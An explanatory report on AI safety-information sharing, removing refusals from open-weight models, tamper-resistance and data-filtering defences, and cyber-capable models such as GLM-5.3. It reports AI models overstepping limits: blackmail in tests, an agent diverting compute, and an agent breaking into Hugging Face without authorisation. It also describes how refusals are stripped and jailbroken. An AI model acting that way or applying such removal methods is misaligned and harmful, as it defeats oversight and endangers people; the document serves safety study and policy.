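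Openness can also benefit a lab directly. Researchers like to publish and build reputations, so a lab that lets them can recruit better people. The lab also gains prestige, and its managers can compare its work with that of others. Publication doesn't end a lab's lead at once, because competitors need time to understand an idea and build it into their products. All of this reduces what the lab loses by sharing in the worked example.

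A rule that forces every lab to share its safeguards could discourage labs from developing them. Economists have long argued that inventors need a period of exclusive use to make their research worth funding, though Bostrom considers the effect of compulsory openness on progress unclear. In the example with a $20 million sales advantage, compulsory sharing would cut the inventor's gain from $32 million to $24 million. The lab would then no longer spend the $30 million needed to develop the method, so nobody would get it. Whoever imposes such a rule should probably also help pay for the research.

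### Why labs might hoard

Besides protecting sales, a lab might engage in safety hoarding to avoid bad publicity, because a paper about a safety problem often describes the lab's own model misbehaving. When Anthropic published test results in 2025 in which Claude resorted to blackmail, some coverage treated Claude as the villain. A company that ran similar tests without publishing them would have avoided those headlines.

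Regulation and public opinion give a lab further reasons to wait. A published flaw can attract an investigation, and regulators can come to expect every lab to adopt a published remedy. A lab might withhold a good method until the law requires one, and then be the only company able to comply. Or it might hold its best work until the public cares more about safety and the announcement would get more attention. These strategies are risky, since another lab may publish the same idea first and a reputation for safety takes years to build. They are also conjectures, since there is no evidence that any lab has withheld a refusal method for these reasons.

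The commercial incentive to withhold safeguards should vary with the kind of harm they prevent. A bank has a strong reason to pay more for a model that won't leak its customers' details. It has hardly any commercial reason to pay more for a model that is slightly less likely to help someone start a pandemic, because it would bear only a tiny part of that harm whichever model it bought. A lab therefore has most to gain by withholding methods for everyday reliability. Unfortunately, these overlap with methods for preventing catastrophic harm. For example, an AI agent that diverts a company's computing power to unauthorised tasks costs the company money and is also a warning of worse to come.

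### The parallel with crash data

Self-driving car companies face a similar choice. Sharing records of crashes and near-crashes could make every company's cars safer, but companies rarely release more of them than the law requires. To find out why, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed twelve company employees who work with these records (*My Precious Crash Data*, 2025).

The interviewees saw safety knowledge as private and as a competitive advantage for their company. The data were also expensive to assemble and contained clues about the company's machine learning models and infrastructure, so sharing them was politically delicate even between teams in the same company. Tools for sharing already existed, but Sandhaus and colleagues concluded that the companies mainly lacked a reason to use them.

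Twelve interviews are too few to show how common these attitudes are, but the result is roughly what we would expect from the worked example. A crash is easy to attribute to the company whose car was involved, so a company with a better safety record can hope to profit from that record. Misuse of a chatbot is often harder to trace, which should make AI labs somewhat more willing to share.

The proposed remedies apply quite well to refusal training. Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that companies, researchers and officials work out which safety knowledge ought to be public. They also propose a shared virtual platform where companies could pool crash-prone road scenes without revealing how their own cars handle them. The equivalent for refusals would be a shared collection of difficult requests that each lab could test its model on while keeping its training method private. Universities could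 act as intermediaries, and policymakers could require companies to share some data while protecting what is commercially sensitive.

### What the labs already exchange

AI labs have a private channel of roughly this kind. In March 2025 all the members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a voluntary agreement to exchange certain safety information. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the agreement covers weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. It focuses mainly on weapons of mass destruction and advanced cyberattacks.

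The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols under this arrangement. They had also used it to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use requests in biology and cybersecurity. This work is close to calibration, the hardest part of refusal training.

It is hard to tell how much this has achieved, because the Forum gives no figures for how often members share or how many weaknesses they have fixed as a result. Felstead noted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that very few details of the mechanism were public. The choice of subjects makes commercial sense, since a jailbreak found on one model may work on others, and a lab loses few sales by warning its rivals. The arrangement also protects members' intellectual property, so a lab can take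 part without revealing the training method that makes its refusals better than its rivals'.

The agreement initially covered only Forum members, which left out many of the smaller developers that could use the help most. By early 2026 the Forum planned to try sharing with outsiders, starting with other leading AI companies. Exchanges between companies also don't inform the public. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) distinguishes voluntary information sharing from incident reporting and warns that a single mechanism for both could serve neither purpose well.

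### Does antitrust law stand in the way?

Labs say that competition law makes them cautious about working together. In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some of these, such as price fixing, and judge most others by whether the benefits to competition outweigh the harm. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) thinks that much joint safety work could pass this test, but that fear of an investigation may still deter companies. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used models that were already public. Felstead suggests that worries about regulators may have been the reason, though both companies also had an obvious commercial reason not to show a rival their unreleased products.

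Official US antitrust guidance on collaboration between competitors is unsettled. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their 2000 guidelines in December 2024. By July 2026 they were working on new ones, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives joint research some protection. It requires courts to weigh a qualifying project's benefits and can limit damages to the actual loss, rather than the triple damages that antitrust plaintiffs can normally claim. In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane (2026) favour a new bill to reassure companies that want to collaborate on AI security.

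In the autumn of 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down and for the government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation on safety (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). AI companies then sought a broad exemption from antitrust law so that they could coordinate a slowdown. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and antitrust exemptions. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

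Most of this dispute has little to do with refusal training. An agreement to delay products restricts output, which antitrust law exists partly to prevent. A lab that publishes a paper on refusals makes no agreement with anyone, so antitrust law can't explain a decision to keep the paper private. Exchanging jailbreaks carries some legal risk, but the Forum's members have evidently found a way to do it. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, a lawyer's assessment from September 2026, also finds more room for joint safety work under existing law than the argument over exemptions suggests. An agreement between the leading labs on what all their models must refuse would be a harder case, because customers who wanted a more permissive product could complain that the labs had agreed not to compete on it.

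Such an agreement might come through a standards body. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch one by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Askell and colleagues contrast two earlier attempts at self-regulation: the American nuclear industry's inspection body, which experts generally consider a success, and a weaker programme in the chemical industry. The nuclear body may work better because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor it and impose penalties. A standards body without government oversight would lack that backing.

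### When a safety method also helps a rival

Some safety methods also make models more capable, which gives a lab another reason to keep those methods private. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers. Researchers developed it partly to make AI safer, and it also helped produce chatbots that people would pay for. Anthropic's Constitutional AI can serve both purposes too, because a developer can change its written principles to train for better programming instead of better refusals.

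Governments face a similar choice. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, a forum essay, argues that states should publish their alignment methods, which are ways to make AI systems act as intended, and keep their capability research secret. If the United States finds a better way to detect deception by an AI system, publishing it makes a rival's systems safer too and lowers the risk that anyone loses control. The essay accepts that some methods improve both safety and ability. It recommends removing the sensitive details where possible and otherwise accepting a small loss, which is reasonable when the loss is small. But it overstates its case in saying that publishing alignment methods has no strategic downside, since training on human feedback is an alignment method and plainly helped developers build better products.

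*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) says that joint work could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal other national secrets, or let a hostile partner plant a hidden weakness in shared software. Rivals have nevertheless cooperated when they had a strong enough common interest. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons.

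Bucknall and colleagues judge that it is easier to cooperate on shared protocols and ways of verifying claims about AI systems than on shared infrastructure or tests of dangerous abilities. By that standard, an American lab could fairly safely share a written refusal policy or a widely known training method with a Chinese developer. A detailed set of test questions on biological weapons would be much riskier to share, because the questions could show which lines of research the experts fear most.

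## Why can refusals be removed from open-weight models, and can that be prevented?

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its refusals, because refusal training changes how the model answers but leaves most of its knowledge in place. Nobody has found a reliable way to prevent this. Developers can make removal slower, or they can leave dangerous material out of the training data so that removing the refusals exposes less. Leaving material out has worked better so far, but mainly for specialised knowledge such as biology and much less for general skills such as hacking.

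### Why the refusal is shallower than the knowledge

A model's knowledge and its refusals are stored in the same weights, but the refusals come from far less training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, from trillions of tokens. Refusal training comes later, and a handful of examples was enough to teach the model LIMA basic refusal.

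Refusal training also doesn't require a model to forget anything. A small change is usually enough to make the desired answer more probable. The model learns to detect a certain kind of request and start its answer with a refusal. It can refuse to help a shoplifter and still keep everything it learned about shoplifting. It needs that knowledge because, under the same policy, it should help a shopkeeper prevent theft.

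*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 paper by Jain and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning usually produces a "wrapper", a thin layer over abilities the model still has. A little more fine-tuning on a related task can bring those abilities back.

As a language model processes a request, it represents the text so far as long lists of numbers. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in open-weight chat models depended on a single direction in these numbers, roughly one pattern that separates requests the model will refuse from those it will answer. When they suppressed that pattern, the models stopped refusing, with reportedly little loss of ability, as Fafuła (2026) recounts in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*. Later work by Wollschläger and colleagues found several such directions, so the original picture was probably too simple. Even so,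 refusal occupies a small part of what a model computes, whereas a model's knowledge of chemistry is much more spread out and is used for many other tasks.

Anyone with the weights can therefore remove the refusals cheaply, by training the model further or editing the weights. Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, cites a 2023 case in which researchers cut the refusal rate of a model with 70 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) to about 1% for less than $200. Even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals by accident, according to *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026).

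None of this requires knowing how the developer trained the refusals, so keeping the training method secret does almost nothing to protect an open-weight model, and publishing it gives very little help to people who want to remove the refusals.

### What stripped models will answer

In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that Hadley directs, released the first results of a benchmark on terrorist misuse of AI. The team graded nearly 2,500 responses from 23 open-weight and four closed models. It had listed 152 ways terrorists could misuse AI, and this first run covered 26 of them. Every prompt was a single text question, and the testers didn't follow up, ask again after a refusal or use a jailbreak. They wrote three versions of each request, one with an openly harmful purpose, one with no particular purpose and one with a benign purpose such as research.

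The models fully refused 57% of the time, and Tech Against Terrorism reports that around a third of the responses gave usable help that a web search wouldn't easily find. In 15% of responses, the model first refused and then supplied the content.

Two of the 27 were stripped models that third parties had made from open-weight models and posted on mainstream repositories. One complied with 89% of the requests and the other with 100%. If the overall refusal rate includes these two, and every model received the same number of prompts, the other 25 fully refused about 61% of the time.

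Only two models with their refusals removed were tested, and a model can agree to help but give a useless answer. The results for the ordinary models probably make them look safer than they are, since a real user could rephrase a request or try again. Changing only the stated reason, from a harmful purpose to research, raised compliance from 17% to 42%, so lying about the purpose of a request can make a model more likely to comply even when its refusals are intact.

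Closed models didn't always have better refusals than open-weight ones. Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest alongside Anthropic's Claude, with the Chinese developer MiniMax close behind. A developer can evidently train fairly good refusals into an open-weight model, but can't make sure they stay there.

Hadley cautions that removing refusals from the largest models may not work and can damage them. Researchers have demonstrated targeted removal on Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, but it wasn't publicly known in July whether the method would work on the newest and largest models. Size also limits who can use a copy without refusals, because a model with 2.8 trillion parameters needs far more hardware than anyone has at home. Hadley calls this a logistics barrier rather than a safety property. The barrier disappears once somebody with enough servers runs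 the model for others.

### What removal does to the rest of the model

People who distribute stripped models tend to say that removal takes out the refusals and changes nothing else. Fafuła, an independent researcher, tested this in July 2026 on a task unrelated to refusals. Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and a stripped version of each were given a fixed set of analysts' briefs on a company listed in Warsaw and had to predict whether its shares would rise or fall. Each of the four models made every prediction five times, covering 60 companies over 18 weeks, so the test produced 21,600 predictions.

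Stripping affected more than refusals. The two original models completed all 10,800 of their decisions without refusing, but the stripped versions made more optimistic choices. Stripped Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and stripped Qwen 7.4 points more often. Both also gave longer explanations and used fewer words that express uncertainty.

Other effects differed between the two families. Stripped Gemma became slightly less confident in its predictions, while stripped Qwen became more confident. Qwen chose a one-week time horizon in about 95% of its decisions before it was stripped and about 55% afterward. None of the models had any skill at picking shares, so these were changes in inclination rather than ability.

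The effects in the study may partly reflect one person's technique, because the same person stripped both models of refusals. Fafuła registered three predictions in advance, and only the one about optimism was clearly supported. A whole run also had to be discarded because the stripped Gemma came with an outdated formatting file that garbled its instructions. An ordinary user would probably never have noticed the problem.

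Anyone who builds an automated system on a stripped model is therefore using a model that makes somewhat different decisions, in ways that are hard to predict. That is a problem for a business that wants an assistant with fewer refusals, but it is a weak deterrent to criminals, because the stripped models still followed instructions well. Stripped Qwen did as well as the original on every measure of instruction following that Fafuła recorded.

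### Training refusals to survive tampering

Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard survives deliberate changes to the weights. Several research teams have tried to train it into models before release. One well-known method, TAR, rehearses the attack. At each round of training, the software simulates an attempt to remove the refusals, measures how harmful the tampered model has become, and then adjusts the original weights so that the same attempt would achieve less. A second term in the formula protects the model's usefulness:

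loss = harmfulness after simulated tampering + λ × damage to ordinary answers

λ is the weight the developer gives to ordinary answers. Setting it too low makes the model resist tampering but turns it into a poor assistant, while setting it too high keeps the model useful but leaves the protection weak.

Another method, SEAM, is designed on the assumption that tampering will happen. It is meant to link the model's harmful and harmless abilities, so that training the model to give harmful answers makes it worse at everything else. A third method, circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful requests and is meant to leave its other processing intact.

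These defences have done much worse in tests by other researchers than in the papers that introduced them. Those papers often reported that the defences held for thousands or even tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one adjustment of the weights on a small batch of examples. Casper and colleagues put the best result from outside tests at only several hundred steps. They add that longer-lasting defences tend to make the model lose much of its general knowledge and fluency. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparisons partly because earlier tests had found both problems.

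Part of the trouble was that each team chose its own attacks and measures, so Hossain and colleagues built a common test. They applied it to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of one Llama model with published defences. They tried nine kinds of tampering, used an automated search to find the most effective settings, and scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1. They counted only attempts that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by at most 10%. This limit strengthens the result, since a model that complies with every request but can no longer give competent answers would be of little use. For every model, at least one kind of tampering produced a harmfulness score above 0.74.

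In May 2026, Kuo, Smith and Yadav reported in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that TAR and SEAM also fail against simpler, well-known methods that they were not designed to resist. They found that an additional defence reduced the success of those methods by only 10–20%.

The developer of an open-weight model is at a disadvantage because it has to choose its defence first. Attackers can then study the released weights for as long as they like, and the developer can't log their failed attempts or close their accounts. A defence trained against one kind of tampering may do nothing against another. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make removing them inconvenient.

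Even that aim may be unrealistic. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Only one person has to pay this, because everyone else can copy the result. If a much better defence raised the price of removal to $50,000 and 10,000 people downloaded the stripped copy, the cost would average $5 per person. Such a defence would usefully delay the first stripped copy and discourage amateurs, but it wouldn't keep a popular model's refusals in place for long.

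### Leaving the knowledge out

Data filtering avoids this contest, because a stripped model can't reveal what it never learned.

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested this in 2025. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, varying only which text they removed from the training data. They targeted knowledge related to biological weapons, which they measured with harmless questions on related topics such as virology and laboratory techniques.

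Their filter had two stages. The first flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a specialist word list. About 92% of documents were not flagged and were kept without further checks, which helped keep the filtering below 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on examples labelled by experts separated flagged documents about the dangerous topics from ordinary biology. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the total.

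The filtered models did badly on the dangerous topics and as well as the unfiltered one on everything else the researchers measured. They still did badly on those topics after the researchers fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on up to 300 million tokens of text about them. The defences that developers add after pretraining failed after less than a tenth as much fine-tuning.

Filtering holds up better because an attacker has to teach the model the missing subject, which takes suitable text and more training, whereas removing a refusal exposes something already in the weights. But the experiment's 300 million tokens were only about 0.05% of the models' original training data, so it doesn't show that a well-funded attacker would fail. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much the need to collect the text would hinder an attacker.

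An attacker may not need to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information provided to it, for example in a scientific paper included with the question or through a web search. Filtering had left the model's general ability to read and reason intact, as the researchers intended. Circuit breaking helped against this when combined with filtering, but none of the defences they tested withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied documents.

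How much this matters depends on how well a model that lacks the filtered knowledge can use what it finds. Human experts are better than beginners at searching for answers in their own field, because they know what to look for and can spot a bad source. Models trained on more material about a field may have the same advantage, but as of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models. If they do, filtering would still hamper someone who relies on the model to search, but it would hardly affect someone who already has the right document.

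Filtering also denies knowledge to legitimate users. The developer of a closed model can block virology questions from most people but allow them from a vaccine laboratory with vetted access. A filtered open-weight model answers those questions poorly for everyone, unless the laboratory trains it on the subject.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to reduce a different ability, hacking, in a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It released the model in October 2026 and published the weights in November. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training. During that training the model kept getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in the data for mid-training,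 the stage between pretraining and post-training, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning.

Moonshot removed both from the version it planned to publish and kept the general programming tasks. According to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company didn't want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

Unusually, Moonshot also measured what the filtering had achieved. Its in-house test asked models to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, with three attempts at each task. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

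| Model | Hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (the predecessor) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without filtering | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (a rival open-weight model) | 85.7% |

The filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the model's hacking score still rose 47.7 points over Kimi K3's, about five-sixths of the 57.2-point gain it would have made without filtering.

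Outside tests also show that the filtered model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, remained a capable hacker. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes trials on simulated company networks. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that Kimi completed the attack on a small network in three of ten attempts, against two of ten for Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only through vetted access. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither completed the attack on the most difficult network. With so few attempts and no human defenders, the tests are weak evidence of how either model would perform against a well-protected company.

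The Institute's testers didn't have to remove the model's refusal training either, because the model refused none of their hacking tasks. The filtering was therefore the only safeguard in the weights that could have limited what the model did for them, and it left most of its hacking ability intact.

### Why filtering suits knowledge better than skill

Some of the difference between the two results comes from the subject matter. Much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon consists of particular facts and techniques in a recognisable set of documents, and a model can write a contract or debug a website without them. But hacking uses the same abilities as ordinary programming, such as reading unfamiliar code, working out how it will handle unexpected input, and trying again when something fails. Moonshot could not have removed all of these abilities without damaging the programming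 skill its customers pay for.

Hacking knowledge is even harder to separate out because defenders need it too. A programmer who wants to fix a security flaw has to understand how someone could exploit it, and often has to demonstrate the exploit to check that the fix works. Casper and colleagues therefore list hacking as an open question for data filtering.

Reinforcement learning can also make document filtering less effective, because a model may work out through practice techniques that the filter removed from its training documents. For example, a model that practises finding faults in complicated programs may become better at finding security faults, even if none of the exercises mentions security.

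However, the two projects differed in more than their subject:

| | *Deep Ignorance* | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the model | 6.9 billion parameters | About 2.8 trillion |
| Material removed | Text on dual-use biology | Security-related text and practice tasks |
| Stage of training | From the start of pretraining | Mid-training and reinforcement learning |
| Measure | Multiple-choice and similar questions | Working attacks on real software |

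Moonshot started from a model that had already been pretrained, presumably on a lot of material about computer security. Filtering out that material from the beginning might have reduced the model's score further. A developer could test this by training two programming models from scratch, one with security material and one without, but this would be very expensive at Kimi's size.

In the evidence Casper and colleagues reviewed, filtering works best when it covers an entire field of science or engineering, and it has failed for some niche topics. One likely reason is that a model can infer a few missing facts from related information. Filtering also doesn't reliably instil habits such as refusing harmful requests. Researchers tried one version of it on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, and it didn't work. Developers publish so little about their filters that it is hard to say why filtering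 succeeds in some cases and fails in others.

### What is still missing

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems with open-weight models, several of which concern defences. Researchers don't know whether training after pretraining can ever remove knowledge deeply, or only hide it. Casper and colleagues suggest running tamper-resistance training for much longer, starting it during pretraining, or training against a much wider variety of attacks. Another idea is to teach a model false information about dangerous procedures, so that it would give confident but wrong answers if its refusals were removed. So far this has been hard to do at scale without affecting the model's other beliefs. No defence yet both survives tampering and stops a model from using dangerous documents that a user supplies.

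To learn how dangerous an open-weight model could become, its developer has to try removing the safeguards, because tests of the unmodified model don't show what it could do after someone changes it. Hadley argues that every developer of a leading open-weight model should do this before release and publish the result, but knew of no major release where the developer had done so for the direct removal of refusals. Casper and colleagues knew of one related case: OpenAI reported testing gpt-oss with hostile fine-tuning before it published the weights.

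Such a test can help a developer decide whether to release a model, though it can't make the refusals permanent. If the developer finds that the model without its refusals could give serious help with a weapon, it can filter the training data and retrain, or keep the model closed. It could also release the model in stages, for example by starting with a small group of users or by keeping part of the model on its own servers, although users might be able to reconstruct a small missing part. The developer has these options only until it publishes the full weights.

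## Does keeping the strongest models closed keep their abilities from criminals?

Keeping the strongest models closed keeps their abilities from criminals for a few months, until someone publishes the weights of a model that is about as good. In 2026 it took less than five months for such a model to appear with the ability that worried the American labs most, building cyberattacks with hardly any human help. However, the attacks investigators have described so far mostly use familiar methods that weaker models could already handle.

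### A model for selected defenders

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but didn't put it on general sale. Instead, it let selected organisations use the model for defence under a scheme called Project Glasswing, according to *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026). The company regarded Mythos Preview as the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. An exploit is a program that turns a flaw in software into an attack, for example by reading private files or taking over the machine.

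Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level fairly soon and wanted defenders to find the flaws first. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post by Anthropic staff, reports that participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

In June Anthropic tried a looser arrangement, releasing Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to vetted organisations. This lasted three days. On 12 June the US Commerce Department required a licence for foreign access to the two models because of the bypass that Amazon researchers had found. Anthropic then switched both off worldwide, so American customers lost them too. Fable 5 didn't return until July.

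Four days after the order, the Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, released an open-weight model called GLM-5.2. Anyone could download a model capable of hacking, while American hospitals and banks could not use Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

GLM-5.2 was a poor substitute for them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US government. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's hacking ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. On ExploitBench, a test of building exploits, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

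CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's refusals. The model declined most of the openly malicious hacking questions but never refused any of the ten tasks that involved building an exploit step by step. Those tasks had no stated criminal purpose and looked much like ordinary security work.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it completed safety checks. Baptista and Chen of Reuters quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying an open release.

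Z.ai had started from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and trained it on longer, more varied exercises. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* adds that the exercises included practice at finding vulnerabilities. So the company had deliberately trained the skill that Moonshot later tried to reduce in Kimi K3.1 Pro.

During the delay, selected security partners tried the model in controlled settings. Z.ai added refusal training, a system to screen risky requests and another to monitor the model's work. It planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. Most of these protections work only when Z.ai runs the model itself, and the company acknowledged it couldn't control what people did with the published weights.

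Z.ai released the weights at the end of August under the MIT licence, which lets people use and change them for almost any purpose. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* calls the two-week review a temporary guardrail, in contrast to the lasting restrictions OpenAI and Anthropic place on their best hacking models. Two weeks is enough time for a fair number of tests, but it gives software makers very little time to fix what the testers find.

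### How close GLM-5.3 came to the closed models

Z.ai, Anthropic and CAISI all compared GLM-5.3 with American models. Vonk (2026) reports Anthropic's and CAISI's results in *Open weights, no brakes*, and Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's.

| Tester | Task | GLM-5.3 | American model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Find and confirm flaws (CyberGym) | 84.5% | 83.8% (Mythos 5) |
| Z.ai | Build exploits (ExploitBench) | 54.4% | 78.0% (Mythos 5) |
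| Anthropic | Build complete exploits (ExploitBench) | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts (Mythos Preview) |
| Anthropic | Take full control of open-source programs | 4% of 100 tasks | 6% of 100 tasks (Mythos Preview) |
| CAISI | Build exploits (ExploitBench) | 61.1% | 100% (best American score) |
| CAISI | Build exploits (ExploitGym) | 9.4% | 44.4% (best American score) |

ExploitBench covers 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. Anthropic made 410 attempts, an average of ten per flaw, and counted only complete exploits. CAISI took the best of three attempts and gave credit for partial success, so its percentages are much higher. Both switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so the scores compare the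 models' abilities but are a poor guide to what an ordinary customer could get from them.

GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12.2% of Anthropic's ExploitBench attempts and Mythos Preview in 13.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. In a second test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded at four, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had both scored zero. Anthropic concluded that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold, although four successes is a small number.

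An Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 examine a popular browser for a day, spending less than an hour of their own time on it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. In another session, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack in eight hours, which would have cost about $20 at Z.ai's prices. These are single demonstrations by experts, so they don't show how often a beginner would succeed.

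CAISI called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" but put it about four months behind the best American models. That fits Anthropic's finding quite well, because Mythos Preview was a week old in mid-April, four months before GLM-5.3 was announced. GLM-5.3 had roughly caught up with the model that Anthropic withheld in April, but by then the American labs had stronger models. In Z.ai's own timed test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-building tasks in six hours and Mythos 5 completed 247.

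Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 harder scenarios based on real incidents. Each required the model to plan an attack in several stages and recover when a step failed. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model never refused and completed three of the scenarios at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Closed models had begun to show similar progress with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

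Irregular also found a reason to distrust some tests. It asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source programs. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training. It could compare the remembered version with the altered one, which it couldn't do with a company's private software. The model reproduced code from memory even when Irregular told it not to. Closed models also remember code, so the comparison between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview may still be fair, but the scores could overstate how well either would do on unfamiliar software. However, memory can't explain the unknown browser flaws.

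### How well GLM-5.3's refusals held

Anthropic tried three ways of getting past GLM-5.3's safeguards, 50 times each, in simulated settings. The least effective worked 64% of the time, and removing the refusals from the weights worked every time. Without its refusals, the model did as well as before on science questions. Removing them cost Anthropic about $4,400 in computing. Modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release.

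Fasano and colleagues write that none of these attacks succeeded against Claude with its safeguards on. Only one of the three was possible, though, because the other two need more control than Anthropic gives its customers. The comparison is therefore mainly evidence that a closed model is harder to tamper with, and much weaker evidence about whether Anthropic trains better refusals than Z.ai.

Anthropic also competes with Z.ai, whose models are cheaper and open. Vonk points out that anyone who reads Anthropic's findings as proof that closed models are better is relying on a company that profits from that conclusion. Still, CAISI and Irregular reached similar conclusions about GLM-5.3's ability, and so did Z.ai, which had an obvious reason to advertise it. Anthropic's description of the model as released "without meaningful safeguards" is harsher than the facts justify. GLM-5.3 refuses over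 90% of clearly harmful requests until someone interferes with it, and Anthropic didn't mention Z.ai's two weeks of safety work.

### The case for giving everyone the tools

Z.ai argued that open-source maintainers and small security teams need strong tools as much as the large organisations Anthropic had chosen, and that the world "must also have an open shield". Attackers can study any open-source program, but many of these programs depend on a few volunteers who would struggle to join a selective scheme. Z.ai offered to scan their code. It claimed that its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, in widely used software such as the Linux kernel.

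The best example for this argument comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. In July, an OpenAI agent acting without authorisation broke into the company. Safeguards on American models blocked Hugging Face's request for help with the investigation, so the company used GLM-5.2. Defenders have to handle malicious code to analyse an attack, and a filter can easily misclassify this work as an attack.

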